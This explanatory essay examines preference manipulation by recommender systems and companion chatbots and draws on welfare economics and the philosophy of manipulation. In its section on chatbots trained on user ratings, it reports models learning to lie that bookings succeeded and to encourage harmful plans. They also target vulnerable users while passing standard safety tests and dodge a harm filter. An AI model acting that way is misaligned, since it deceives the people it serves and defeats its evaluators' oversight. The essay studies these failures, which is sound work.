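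The mathematics can't determine which preferences should count. Three rounds at 0.4 followed by seven at 0.8 describes the narrow feed, but it could equally describe Ana's first ten piano lessons. Carroll and colleagues make the same point about their conspiracy example, where the influence can seem welcome if the same numbers are given a different story.

They compare eight objectives and find that each one either allows undesirable influence or is too cautious to be very useful. The most cautious objective permits a plan only if it scores at least as high as the system doing nothing under every set of preferences the person could come to have. If doing nothing would leave the user with varied content, this rule forbids the narrow feed, because under her initial preferences the feed scores 4.0 and doing nothing scores 5.0. For Bob, it forbids everything except doing nothing. With the same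 numbers, it would also forbid the piano lessons, although Ana wanted to become someone who enjoys playing. The model cannot directly express that meta-preference, and Carroll and colleagues suggest adding one by letting people rate the change from one set of preferences to another.

### Penalizing departures from natural change

One proposed remedy is to allow only the preference changes that would have happened without the system. Suppose the user in the ten-round example would have started to prefer narrow content after five rounds anyway, and that varied content stays worth 0.5 to her throughout. Under these natural preferences, five rounds of varied content followed by five of narrow content score 5 × 0.5 + 5 × 0.8 = 6.5. Narrow content from the start scores 5 × 0.4 + 5 × 0.8 = 6.0. The system therefore does best if it follows the change in her tastes instead of speeding it up.

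Nobody can observe how a user would have changed without the system, so Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) estimate it in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. They train a model on past recommendations and choices to infer users' preferences and predict how those preferences would develop under a different recommender. They use a recommender that picks posts at random as a stand-in for having no recommender.

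They then train a recommender on three equally weighted scores. The first is how much users engage with its choices given the preferences it has induced. The other two are how much they would have engaged with the same choices given their initial preferences and given their natural preferences. A recommender that shifts people's preferences far from what they would have been scores badly on the last two.

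The researchers tested this on simulated users whose preferences they could read directly. The scores are averages over 1,000 simulated users.

| Recommender | Induced preferences | Initial preferences | Natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| One round ahead, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

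Without the penalty, the long-horizon recommender got the most engagement by moving users to tastes that were easier to satisfy. Judged by users' initial preferences, the content it gave them had slightly negative value. The penalty largely prevented this, but engagement fell from 7.49 to 5.28. The researchers describe the drop as slight, though a fall of about 30% would matter a great deal to a company that earns its money from engagement.

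Outside a simulation, the scores would have to come from the estimated model, which overrated the unpenalized long-horizon recommender. It put that recommender's score for natural preferences at 2.05, when the true figure was −1.09. The model still ranked the penalized recommender higher, so using it would have led to the right choice between the two. But the researchers had designed the simulation so that manipulation would be rewarded, and they warn that real preferences are more complicated. They also use "preferences" to mean only the tastes behind immediate choices, the shallowest of Kanwal and Tran's layers.

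A deeper difficulty is that natural change is a statistical baseline for what would have happened, which may be neither good nor what the person wanted. Someone drifting towards extremism on his own would count as changing naturally, and a system that helped him reconsider would be penalized. By the same standard, a piano teacher would be penalized for changing a student's tastes. A random feed is also an odd model of life without a recommender, since people don't come across news or music at random anywhere else. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that the method will penalize some harmless changes, and present it as a deliberately cautious starting point.

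### Removing the reason to influence a delicate state

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) try to remove the incentive itself. They call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to specify a reward for it and easy to do harm by deliberately influencing it. For example, few people would trust a company to specify which political beliefs its users ought to have, and a system that gained by changing those beliefs could do a lot of damage.

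Their method scores each action as if the delicate state had developed the way it would under some default action. In the ten-round example, suppose the default is varied content and the delicate state is the user's tastes. Narrow content then scores 10 × 0.4 = 4.0, although it would actually earn 6.8. Varied content scores 5.0, so the system chooses it. In the diagram, this deletes the path that runs through her tastes and keeps the direct path from posts to clicks. The system can still learn what she likes, but changing her tastes doesn't raise its score.

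A system can change a person's tastes even when it has no incentive to do so. If narrow content earned 0.55 clicks a round from the start, it would score 5.5 against 5.0 without any credit for changing her tastes, so the system would choose it and her tastes would still shift. Farquhar and colleagues therefore also require the delicate state to be stable, meaning that side effects are unlikely to harm it. They compare such a state to a puzzle box, which opens easily when pressed in the right places but survives random fumbling. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, because most people can think critically when influences pull them in many directions. This is a hypothesis, and proving that a given state is stable remains, in their words, "an open challenge".

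Designers using this method also need to know how a user's tastes would have developed under the default action. Experiments alone cannot establish this beyond a single step, so designers need a model of the user, as they do for natural shifts. Kasirzadeh and Evans point out that if the model becomes outdated, a user who becomes interested in politics for her own reasons would keep getting a feed built for her earlier interests.

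### Chatbots trained on users' ratings

The same problem can arise in chatbots if developers train them on user ratings. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. Most of their experiments used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model that was small even for 2024 and that its developers had already trained to behave safely.

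In each training cycle, the chatbot talked to the simulated users, other language models rated the conversations as a user might, and the researchers retrained the chatbot on those with the highest and lowest ratings. The conversations began from 128,000 different prompts and covered four kinds of use.

| Setting | What simulated users rated highly | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|---|
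| Talking about personal problems | Support for something harmful they already wanted to do | Encourage it |
| Booking a trip when the booking tool fails | Hearing nothing about an error | Say the booking had worked, or cast doubt on the trip |
| Deciding whether to try something harmful | The conversation after a good first experience | Leave out the drawbacks |
| Discussing politics | Agreement | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

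Harmful behaviour appeared within a few cycles and became more extreme as training went on. It also appeared in Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

A chatbot's users probably wouldn't all reward it for encouraging drug use or violence, so the researchers repeated the first setting with a mixed population in which only some users did. These users' background details suggested that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Even when they made up only 2% of the population, the chatbot learned to recognize them and encourage their harmful plans, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The chatbot also learned to do this when the background details didn't mention gullibility, so it needed only some cue that distinguished the two groups.

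Such narrow targeting is hard to detect. When 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained chatbot scored the same as the original model on standard tests for toxicity and for sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. A test would reveal the problem only if it included vulnerable users.

The attempted fixes only partly worked. Mixing in examples of safe behaviour, up to 75% of the training data, reduced the harm very little and improved the chatbot's scores on the standard tests, which made it look safer than it was. The researchers also had another model remove harmful conversations before each round of training. This often helped, but in the booking setting the chatbot stopped lying about bookings and instead learned to talk users out of travelling, which the filter was less likely to catch.

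These results are good evidence that training on ratings can teach a chatbot to influence the people who rate it, but much weaker evidence that it can teach a chatbot to change what people want. The users with personal problems and those discussing politics already held the wants and opinions the chatbot encouraged. Lying about a booking and leaving out the drawbacks of smoking are belief manipulation. Talking a user out of a trip comes closest to preference manipulation, but the chatbot might do even this by making her expect bad weather.

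The conversations were also too short to show a lasting change, since the chatbot learned from only one or two exchanges at a time. To cause a shift like the one in the ten-round example, a system has to act in ways that lower its ratings for several rounds but raise them later. Williams and colleagues tried training over as many as ten exchanges, but the training was unstable and harmful behaviour did not increase significantly. They attributed this to their weak training method and expected manipulation to become more effective as long-horizon methods improved.

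## Why changing what people want may be a different kind of harm

The obvious way to measure how much an influence has harmed Ana is to judge how well her evenings go by her own values. This works when only her payoffs have changed, because her values are the same before and after. If her values have changed, she may be worse off by her old values but not by her new ones.

### Two verdicts on the same evening

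The streak penalty cut the value of Ana's best available evening from 6, with her friends, to 4, with the chatbot. The loss is 2 whether she calculates it before or after the penalty.

Months of use, by contrast, changed the value she places on an evening to 3 with friends and 5 with the chatbot. She stays in, as she did with the streak. This leaves her 2 worse off by her old values (4 instead of 6) but 2 better off by her new ones (5 instead of 3).

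| What changed | Result by her earlier values | Result by her later values |
|---|---|---|
| Payoffs (the streak penalty) | −2 | −2 |
| Beliefs (the lie about her friends) | −2 | −2 |
| Preferences (months of use) | −2 | +2 |

The lie is like the penalty in this respect, because once Ana learns that her friends were never bored with her, she can see that she gave up a 6 for a 4. On this argument, preference manipulation therefore differs from both belief manipulation and payoff manipulation.

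The disagreement doesn't depend on the numbers. Let *u*₀ be her old values and *u*₁ her new ones, and let *a*₀ and *a*₁ be the options she chooses under each. She always chooses the best option by the values she has at the time, so *u*₀(*a*₁) ≤ *u*₀(*a*₀) and *u*₁(*a*₁) ≥ *u*₁(*a*₀). Ties aside, if a change of values leads her to choose differently among the same options, the new choice is a loss by her old values and a gain by her new ones. This is true of both the piano lessons and the chatbot, so neither the loss nor the gain is by itself evidence that someone has harmed or helped her.

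We can't tell whether Ana is better or worse off by subtracting the 6 she used to get from the 5 she gets now. The 6 is on her old scale and the 5 is on her new one, and we can't tell from her choices how to convert one into the other. Doubling all her new values, to 6 for friends and 10 for the chatbot, would fit her choices equally well, but the subtraction would then give a gain of 4 instead of a loss of 1.

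The argument does assume that tastes can change, which some economists, notably Stigler and Becker, in *De Gustibus*, deny.

### Advertising judged by tastes before and after

Economists ran into the two-scales problem when they tried to decide whether advertising makes people better off. Their usual test counts a change as an improvement if at least one person prefers the result and nobody likes it less. In *Advertising, Welfare Economics and Ethics* (2011), Steedman points out that this test doesn't straightforwardly apply when the change is to people's preferences.

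To compare welfare before and after advertising changes people's tastes, Dixit and Norman (1978), in *Advertising and Welfare*, judged both situations by one set of tastes, either the earlier or the later. They concluded that markets produce too much taste-changing advertising, even when it is judged by the tastes it creates and the resulting profits count as a benefit.

For example, suppose a firm without competitors sells a download that costs nothing to copy. At a price *p* it sells 200 − 10*p* copies, so it earns the most by charging 10 and selling 100. An advertising campaign then makes customers willing to pay 2 more for each copy. Sales become 220 − 10*p*, and the firm now earns the most by charging 11 and selling 110. Its revenue rises from 1,000 to 1,210, so if the campaign cost 150, the firm gains 60.

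The customers pay 1 more for each of the 100 copies they would have bought anyway and 110 for ten extra copies, so they spend 210 more in total. The extra copies are worth 95 to them by their old tastes and 115 by their new ones, so they lose 115 by the old tastes and 95 by the new.

| Tastes used | Customers | Firm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the campaign, for both situations | −115 | +60 | −55 |
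| After the campaign, for both situations | −95 | +60 | −35 |
| Each situation by the tastes of its own time | +105 | +60 | +165 |

Both of the top two rows show that the campaign was wasteful, mainly because customers dislike the higher price whichever tastes they have. But if the campaign had cost only 105, the total would have been −10 by the old tastes and +10 by the new. Dixit and Norman started with a monopoly like this one and found that the case against advertising became stronger when they added competitors.

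The bottom row of the table shows the main objection. *Advertising and Consumer Welfare* (Alston, Chalfant and Piggott, 1997) reports that Fisher and McGowan criticized Dixit and Norman in 1979 for leaving out the value of the advertising itself. If the campaign gave the download prestige, for instance, customers may really enjoy each copy more. An extra 2 on each of the original 100 copies adds 200 for customers, which turns a loss of 95 into a gain of 105.

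Dixit and Norman replied that the real dispute was whether people have preferences about advertising itself or whether advertising changes their preferences about goods. They suspected that some economists would choose the first view because they disliked the implications of the second. Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy later treated advertising as a good in its own right. On their view, the customers wanted prestige all along and the campaign supplied it, so there is only one scale and the bottom row is a fair comparison. But if the campaign changed what the customers wanted, the comparison in the bottom row is mistaken in the same way as subtracting Ana's 5 from her 6.

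Shapiro's *Advertising and Welfare* (1980) raises a narrower objection that applies when there is more than one customer. Suppose the campaign wins over Ben but not Carla. By the new tastes, Ben had been buying too few copies compared with Carla, and the campaign corrects this. Dixit and Norman's calculation misses that gain, so their verdict under the new tastes may be too harsh. Their verdict under the old tastes doesn't have this problem, since Ben was already buying what he wanted.

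Whether advertising is found to be a benefit or a loss overall can depend on the method used to measure its effects. Alston and colleagues studied meat advertising in Australia with a method that counts advertising's direct effect on consumers as well as its effect on prices. Goddard's *Advertising and Consumer Welfare* (1996), a comment on an earlier version of their paper, reports that Dixit and Norman's method put consumers' losses at less than a tenth of the size, which was enough to turn the overall loss into a benefit.

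Steedman describes a case that avoids the dispute. A seller gives up some goods to pay for advertising, which makes buyers keener and so gets the seller better terms of trade. The seller ends up with more of both goods in the economy. Since the total supply is the same, the buyers end up with less of both, so they are worse off by their old tastes, their new tastes or any other ordinary tastes. Ana, by contrast, has the same evenings to choose from as before.

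### Whether manufactured wants count for less

One way to settle the matter would be to discount the new values because of where they came from. In *The Dependence Effect*, the economist John Kenneth Galbraith (1958) argued that nobody can defend production as a way to satisfy wants if production also creates those wants. He compared people who do so to a humanitarian who keeps raising money for hospital beds without noticing that the town doctor is knocking down pedestrians to fill them.

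Galbraith objected to crediting producers with satisfying wants they had created themselves, though he had no objection to strange or even immoral wants as such. By the same reasoning, if the app gave Ana her new values, its maker can't claim credit for the gain of 2 she gets when measured by those values.

He also argued, less convincingly, that manufactured wants can't be very urgent, since a hungry man doesn't need an advertisement to make him want food. An addict's craving may come entirely from someone else's marketing and still be as urgent as hunger.

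In *The 'Non Sequitur' of the 'Dependence Effect'* (1961), Friedrich Hayek accepted that other people's production creates most wants but denied that this makes the wants unimportant. In his view, people are probably born wanting only food, shelter and sex, and learn to want everything else by seeing what others have. For example, nobody wanted novels before they existed. If wants were unimportant because suppliers had created them, literature would be worth little, and schools would be wrong to teach children to like poetry.

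This is a good reply to any general rule against manufactured wants. It also weakens the case for preferring Ana's old values on the grounds that they were more her own, since she presumably learned to enjoy her friends' company partly from those same friends.

But Hayek conceded that Galbraith's conclusions would have some validity if a producer could deliberately determine what consumers want. He thought this was impossible, because each producer competes with many others and because consumers are influenced far more by one another's example.

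A companion chatbot could weaken both of these safeguards. It talks to one person in private, sometimes for months, and can adapt to her replies. If it makes Ana less interested in seeing her friends, she also sees less of the people whose example might have changed her mind back. This would bring her closer to the situation Hayek thought impossible, though the experiments on simulated users don't show that any system can determine what a real person wants.

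### Complaint, endorsement and persistence

Another argument for treating preference manipulation as a separate kind of harm is that it can take away the victim's reason to complain. Ana resents the streak penalty even while she gives in to it. Once months of use have changed her values, she would sincerely tell an interviewer that she likes staying in. She also doesn't complain about the lie while she believes it, but she would once she learned the truth. If her preferences had changed, she could learn everything about how the app works and still be content.

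People rarely lose every reason to complain, however. Kanwal and Tran distinguish several layers of preference, and an app might change what Ana wants for the evening without changing her long-term commitments. She could then enjoy the chatbot every night and still be ashamed of neglecting her friends. She would have no values from which to object only after what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls "global manipulation", the radical reprogramming of all or most of a person's mental states. Philosophers usually discuss this in thought experiments about free will. In ordinary cases the loss is partial, and it is worse when the change reaches deeper layers of preference.

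Ana's later approval may itself be a product of the influence. The inequalities above show that once her values have changed, she will always approve of the choice they lead to. Carroll and colleagues' Bob, who approves of conspiracy theories once a system has converted him to them, is an extreme example. A company therefore can't defend changing its users' preferences just by showing that the users are now satisfied. But this doesn't show that the company harmed them, since a piano pupil's gratitude is also a product of her lessons, and the lessons were still good for her.

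Changes in preference can also outlast whatever caused them. If the app drops the streak penalty, Ana goes out the next evening. But if her values have changed, removing the cause doesn't restore her old ones, and by those values she keeps losing 2 an evening, or 60 over thirty evenings.

But how long a harm lasts is not a reliable way to tell the two kinds apart. A robbery victim may never get their savings back, and some changes in preference are brief. Kanwal and Tran cite evidence that hunger and arousal alter what people want at the moment of choosing, so a supermarket that pipes in the smell of bread may change a shopper's wants only until dinner. Duration affects how bad either harm is.

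### Changes for the better

Many of the best things that happen to people change what they want. Education and much therapy do this deliberately, and friends do it without trying. Kanwal and Tran trace to Aristotle the idea that moral education should train desire, and note that democratic societies ask their institutions to teach values such as fairness and tolerance. Public health campaigns try to make people stop wanting cigarettes, on the grounds that addiction and misinformation shaped that desire.

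The earlier values are the suspect ones in these cases. Kanwal and Tran also cite feminist and critical race scholars who argue that preferences about work, care or obedience may reflect unequal power and shouldn't be taken at face value. Suppose a therapist helps a woman stop wanting to please a violent partner. She may be worse off by her old values, but very few people would say the therapist harmed her.

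The two-scales argument therefore shows that whether changing someone's preferences is harmful can't be determined from the person's own values, but it can't show that the change is harmful. Payoff changes and preference changes both raise the difficulty of choosing a baseline, which in Ana's case means deciding what her evenings would have been like without the app. A preference change also requires deciding which of her values to judge her evenings by.

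### Theories that supply a fixed scale

Choosing between sets of values is necessary only if a person's welfare depends on what she wants, and some philosophers think it doesn't. On an objective theory of welfare, certain things, such as friendship or knowledge, are good for people whether or not they want them. If friendship is one of them, Ana is worse off at home however much she enjoys the chatbot. Hedonists, who hold that welfare is pleasure, also use one standard whatever a person wants, though by theirs Ana might be better off with the chatbot.

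Steedman considers a version of this view in which there is a true ranking of ways to live. Encouraging people to value the wrong things would then be much like giving them false information about a product. Preference manipulation would be a form of belief manipulation and would not pose a special problem.

This is the most serious objection to the two-scales argument, because anyone confident of an objective theory can reject the argument's starting point. Relying on such a theory has two practical problems. First, it may rank friendship above flattery, but it is unlikely to rank Jane Austen above Anthony Trollope, so it leaves many changes of taste undecided, though these matter least. Second, somebody has to say what is on the list of objective goods, and people disagree about this. A company or regulator that claims to know what Ana ought to want can use that claim as an excuse to change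 her preferences.

A compromise is to give more weight to well-informed preferences. Steedman attributes this idea to the philosopher James Griffin but raises a difficulty. If one outcome is slightly better than another by a person's informed preferences but far worse by her uninformed ones, it isn't clear whether the uninformed ones should count for less or for nothing. The compromise also helps less in Ana's case, because she may know exactly as much about her friends and the chatbot as she did before.

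### The same wrong and different harms

Payoff manipulation and preference manipulation may wrong a person in the same way, even if the harm is different. According to Steedman's summary, the philosopher Roger Crisp holds that persuasive advertising can override people's autonomy and treat them merely as a means to someone else's ends. A robber does this too. On a broadly Kantian view, the robber and the manipulator both subject another person to their own will, and it matters little whether they do it by changing her options or what she wants.

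But the same wrong can lead to different harms, since a wrong is something one party does to another and a harm is a way in which someone's life goes worse. The harms here differ in how easily they can be compensated. Giving Ana the equivalent of 2 an evening would make up for the streak penalty, and she would agree that it did. Once her values have changed, it is hard to say what would make up for the change. She has lost evenings with her friends, which mattered by her old values, but giving them back would leave her with something she no longer much wants, and by her new values nobody owes her anything.

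The argument from another's will also misses many cases that involve AI. A feed's learning algorithm may shift users' tastes because doing so produces more clicks, without anyone having intended the shift or known about it. Users' lives can then go worse even though nobody has imposed their will on them. The operator's responsibility would rest on something else, such as negligence, at least until it learned what the feed was doing.

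Although the two harms differ in kind, either can be more severe. A mugging at gunpoint is payoff manipulation, and it is far worse than an advertisement that makes somebody prefer orange squash to lemonade. But a small cancellation fee, also payoff manipulation, is far less harmful than a cult that manipulates a daughter's preferences to turn her against her family. Severity depends on how much the person stands to lose, how long the loss lasts, how many people it affects and whether anyone can reverse it. Whether she can still measure the loss by her own values affects how others can find out about the harm more than how bad it is.

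### Tests of a legitimate change

If some changes in preference are welcome and others are not, there should be a way to tell them apart without first settling which values are correct. Philosophers and researchers have proposed three main tests: whether the person wanted the change, whether it came about in an acceptable way, and whether she would endorse it on reflection.

One test is **whether the person wanted the change**, which depends on their meta-preferences, or preferences about their own preferences. Franklin and colleagues, citing Harry Frankfurt, note that people can reject some of their own preferences, as when someone has a racist instinct and wishes they didn't. The test allows an influence that weakens the instinct, because it fulfills that wish. It also allows Ana's piano lessons.

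Meta-preferences are hard to use as a test when a person has none that apply. Most people have no view about whether they should like one kind of music more than another, and many good changes happen without anyone asking for them. A cynical man may become kinder through a friendship he never expected to change him. A meta-preference can also be bad for the person who has it, because people sometimes want to be a certain sort of person even if it makes them worse off. Franklin and colleagues also say that a weak meta-preference shouldn't automatically override a strong ordinary preference.

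An influence can also change meta-preferences. If a chatbot first persuaded Ana that needing other people is a weakness, she might come to want to care less about her friends, and its later effect on her evenings would then pass the test. Judging that effect by her original meta-preferences would prevent this, but it would also prevent her from ever improving them.

Franklin and colleagues argue that people have preferences about how their preferences form, as well as about which ones they end up with. In Steedman's summary, Crisp similarly claims that many people have, and everyone ought to have, a strong desire not to be manipulated without their knowledge and for no good reason. Colburn and Cass Sunstein each offer a test of whether the process that formed a preference was acceptable. Colburn requires that the person know what that process was, and Sunstein requires that the influence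 engage her capacity for reflective choice.

These requirements are too strict for children, who acquire tastes, manners and much of their sense of fairness by habit, long before they can understand or reflect on the process. Parents couldn't raise a child without this kind of influence. The requirements may also be too lenient for adults. A chatbot could still become the best part of Ana's day after telling her that its maker had designed it for that purpose and asking her to reflect on this.

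Every system makes some choices easier than others, so every feed affects its users' tastes in some way. A designer might offer this as a defence, but it doesn't entitle a company to steer those tastes wherever it earns most. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy rejects a similar defence of nudges with the example of Jones, who can't help bumping into other passengers on a crowded subway car. This doesn't entitle him to shove a rival for a job out of the door and make him late for his interview.

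Frankfurt argued that people can endorse some of their desires and reject others, like an addict who wishes he didn't want the drug. A change in what someone wants might then be legitimate if they would endorse it after thinking it over, with full information, enough time and no pressure. Kanwal and Tran include such reflective endorsement among their aims for AI systems that influence preferences.

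The test would catch a change that Ana came to regret once she understood it. The test is weaker if the change went deep, because she would judge it by her new values. Franklin and colleagues add that the conditions for good reflection are not neutral either. Some people think calm thought reveals their true preferences, while others think emotional moments do. Choosing between these views relies on a meta-preference, which brings back the difficulties of that test.

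Asking the person beforehand doesn't always solve this, because some changes are impossible to judge in advance. The philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience transformative if it teaches someone what she could not have known without it and also changes what she cares about. Her best-known example is having a child. A woman who has never wanted children can't fully know what being a parent would be like for her, so she lacks the experience to judge the change beforehand. If she becomes a parent, she may be glad of it partly because it has changed her, so her later approval may not be an independent judgment of the change.

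Months with a chatbot are probably much less transformative than parenthood. Ana knows in advance roughly what an evening of conversation is like, but she may not be able to foresee how her friends will seem to her after a year of such evenings.

Another philosopher, Richard Pettigrew, has proposed that people facing such choices should give some weight to the values of their past, present and future selves. If we count only Ana's earlier and later values, and give the earlier ones weight *w* and the later ones weight 1 − *w*, the result of her change is −2*w* + 2(1 − *w*) = 2 − 4*w*. This is a gain if *w* is below one half and a loss if it is above. Adding the values this way assumes that a unit on her old scale is worth the same as a unit on her new one, which her choices can't establish. It also leaves *w* to be chosen, and the earlier and later Ana might well disagree about it.

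## Cases that change both wants and payoffs

So far, Ana's evenings have mostly changed for one reason at a time: a penalty, a lie or a shift in what she values. Real influences often combine several of these. Pressure, habit, fines and missing options each make it hard to tell a change in what someone wants from a change in their payoffs.

### Pressure that people call manipulation

In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, the philosopher Klenk describes Mark, a terrible cook who tells his wife Carola that he will hurt himself unless she eats the lunch he made. If she eats it, she does so to avoid something worse, and the food tastes no better to her. In another of Klenk's examples, Taylor hates drinking but joins in to keep his cheap room in a hard-drinking fraternity house. Both cases look like payoff manipulation, yet Klenk treats them as clear cases of manipulation, and most people would probably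 agree. Raz's definition excludes them because the pressure changes the options.

On the trickery account, a manipulator gets someone to adopt a faulty mental state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes an early version by Noggle, in which beliefs, desires and emotions each have standards they can fall short of. A belief falls short if it is false, and an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation. Deception is then a form of manipulation, and so is a guilt trip, which makes someone feel more guilt than the situation warrants. Like Raz's account, this one treats manipulation as a change to beliefs and preferences rather than payoffs. But it can't easily explain what Mark does, since Carola's alarm is reasonable if he means what he says.

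On the pressure account, manipulation is a form of pressure milder than coercion. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a doctor who makes clear he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced she needs it, but she takes it to stay on good terms with him. This account covers Mark and the fraternity, and it makes some manipulation a type of payoff manipulation. It doesn't cover lies that put no pressure on anyone, so most of its defenders claim only that some manipulation is pressure.

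Combining the two covers more cases but doesn't explain what they have in common. Joel Rudinow, who devised the story of Smith and the psychiatric clinic, defined manipulation as influence by deception or by playing on a supposed weakness. In his more recent "Mistake Account", Noggle looks for a common element and argues that pressure works by getting people to act against their own better judgment, so both pressure and trickery cause a mistake. This fits a parent who buys a nagging teenager a phone while knowing she shouldn't, but it fits Carola less well, because she may judge correctly that one bad lunch is better than an injured husband. Klenk proposes that manipulators are negligent, in that they don't choose their method for its power to show the other person good reasons. That could be true of someone who changes wants and of someone who changes payoffs.

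These accounts disagree about which influences count as manipulation, but they can agree on what happened to Carola. Her tastes stayed the same, and refusing became worse for her. The distinction between preferences and payoffs therefore doesn't depend on where manipulation ends and coercion begins. This is useful because writers on AI also disagree about that boundary. Carroll and colleagues, in their survey of manipulation by AI systems, argue that a person who notices an influence and doesn't assent to it is being coerced, which would make nagging a form of coercion.

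Nagging, however, can influence a choice without changing a person's preferences, payoffs or beliefs. Some of its effect does come through payoffs. Going out is worth 2 more to Ana than staying in, so if she would give up 0.5 to avoid each reminder from a chatbot, the prospect of five reminders is enough to keep her at home. But nagging can also wear people down. The philosopher Michael Cholbi suggests that some manipulation exhausts a person's resistance to temptation until she forms intentions that don't reflect her considered values. She could become worse at acting on her wants while her wants, beliefs and payoffs all stayed the same. A companion app's pleas when a user says goodbye might work in either way.

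### Changed tastes or changed prices

Some economists would say that months with a chatbot never changed Ana's preferences. In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, Stigler and Becker (1977) proposed treating tastes as stable over time and similar among people. In their theory, people use goods, time and skill to produce what they ultimately want, such as music appreciation. Someone who has heard a lot of good music gets more from each hour of it, because she has built up what they call "consumption capital". The same enjoyment now takes her less time, so its effective price has fallen, and she listens more even though her tastes are the same.

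Heroin addiction works the other way round in this theory. Each use lowers the euphoria that later doses will produce, so euphoria becomes more expensive. A user who is unwilling to go without euphoria takes more heroin and still gets less euphoria. Stigler and Becker list close contact with certain people among the things that can create a craving, so the theory can also be applied to companionship.

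Suppose, then, that Ana has always wanted companionship. A three-hour evening with friends used to give her 6 units of it, and one with the chatbot gave her 4. Months of practice have raised the chatbot's figure to 5. She has also lost touch with her friends' news and lost some of her ease in company, so an evening with them now gives her only 3.

| Source of companionship | Minutes per unit before | Minutes per unit after |
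|---|---|---|
| Friends | 180 ÷ 6 = 30 | 180 ÷ 3 = 60 |
| Chatbot | 180 ÷ 4 = 45 | 180 ÷ 5 = 36 |

She stays in because the chatbot has become the easier source. Becker later applied the same idea in *Accounting for Tastes* (1996) to social influences such as peer pressure, which he treated as adding to a person's "social capital".

This is a serious challenge to the argument that a change in wants leaves no common scale for measuring harm. If Ana's taste for companionship has stayed the same, the 6 and the 5 are on one scale, and she gets 1 unit less an evening than she used to. The app has still harmed her under this description, but the harm is an ordinary loss, much as if someone had damaged her piano.

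But nobody can observe a unit of companionship, so her choices still can't show whether she has gained or lost. The theory implies that a common scale exists but provides no way to measure where she is on it. An essay published by the Mises Institute goes further and argues that Stigler and Becker rule out changes in taste by definition, because they relabel each one as a change in capital.

Stigler and Becker anticipated the charge that they had only changed the language, and answered it with predictions. One is that a price rise will reduce a beneficial addiction a lot and a harmful one only a little. If a companion app doubled its subscription fee and its heaviest users barely cut back, that would suggest that using it had made companionship harder for them to get. "Harmful" here means only that use today leaves a person with less capital tomorrow. Stigler and Becker say that using such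 a product needn't be unwise, and that a user who correctly foresaw the consequences would be worse off if somebody stopped him.

These predictions are about what people consume, and they don't separate the piano teacher from a manipulator, since both add to their customer's capital. Telling them apart still requires asking whether the customer knew what was happening and wanted it. The theory also makes it harder to see that a lie wrongs the customer in a way that a discount does not. In Stigler and Becker's account, advertising lowers the effective price of a product by making people believe that they get more out of it, and the belief may be false. A lie would then count as a price cut, just as a discount does.

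So the theory mostly restates the moral question in new terms. It does add one useful test, which is whether Ana would accept a free and painless way to enjoy her friends as much as she used to. If she has only become less able to enjoy their company, she should accept, because 6 units are better than 5. If she has stopped caring about their company, the offer may not appeal to her. The test is imperfect, because even then she might accept if she would like to be someone who cares.

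### Fines that weakened a motive

The models in which an outsider adds a payment *t* to an action's worth, *u*, also assume that changing *t* doesn't change *u*. The economist Samuel Bowles has argued at length against this assumption. According to *The Moral Economy*, Boston Review's review of his book of the same name, economists usually treat incentives and morals as "additively separable", meaning that one can vary without affecting the other. Bowles thinks incentives can displace moral motives, an effect economists call crowding out.

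The most famous evidence comes from ten private day-care centres in Haifa. The centres closed at four in the afternoon, and when parents came late, a teacher had to wait with the children. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, counted late arrivals for four weeks. Then six of the centres, chosen at random, announced a fine of 10 shekels per child for parents who were ten minutes late or more. The fine was under $3 at the time, and the monthly fee was about $380. Twelve weeks later, the centres dropped the fine without explanation, and the researchers kept counting for another four weeks.

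| Average late arrivals per centre per week | Before the fine | During the fine | After the fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Lateness doubled after the fine was introduced and stayed high after it was removed. The increase after the fine ended was not statistically significant in this study. *The Second Day-Care Center Study* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2005), a follow-up with ten centres over 18 weeks, found the same pattern, and this time the further increase was significant. Its figures for each family showed that lateness rose most among the families who had been late most often before the fine.

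Gneezy and Rustichini offered two main explanations and concluded that they couldn't decide between them with their data. The first is that parents inferred from the fine that 10 shekels was the worst that would happen if they were late, and still believed this after the fine ended. Before the fine, a parent who was often late might have feared something drastic, such as the centre expelling the child, because the contract didn't mention lateness. The second is that the fine changed how parents saw the teacher's waiting, from a kindness they shouldn't abuse to a service they could buy.

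An example with invented numbers shows why changes in wants and changes in payoffs are hard to tell apart. Suppose an extra quarter of an hour at work is worth 3 to a parent, but his guilt at keeping a teacher waiting is a loss of 4, so he comes on time. If a fine of 2 also removes the guilt, he is better off by 1 when he is late. If the fine then ends and the guilt doesn't come back, he gains the full 3 by being late. The numbers would all be the same if the loss of 4 came from fear of expulsion instead of guilt.

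The first explanation is a change in belief. The second looks more like a change in preference, but it may also be a change in belief. A parent may oppose exploiting kindness as much as before but no longer think that kindness is involved. Bowles similarly describes some preferences as dependent on the situation, with incentives serving as cues to what the situation is. A lasting change in how much parents cared about teachers would be a stronger result, but four weeks without a fine is too short to establish it.

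Later attempts to reproduce the effect have had mixed results. In *Testing a Fine is a Price in the Lab*, Kornhauser, Lu and Tontrup (2019) paid people in advance to do a task. Anyone who backed out kept the money but left a partner with extra work. Some participants faced no fine for backing out, some faced a small fine, and some faced a fine in proportion to the extra work. The fines went to the partner. Average performance was the same in all three groups, but the fines made people who generally cared about others less likely to do the work and more selfish people more likely to do it.

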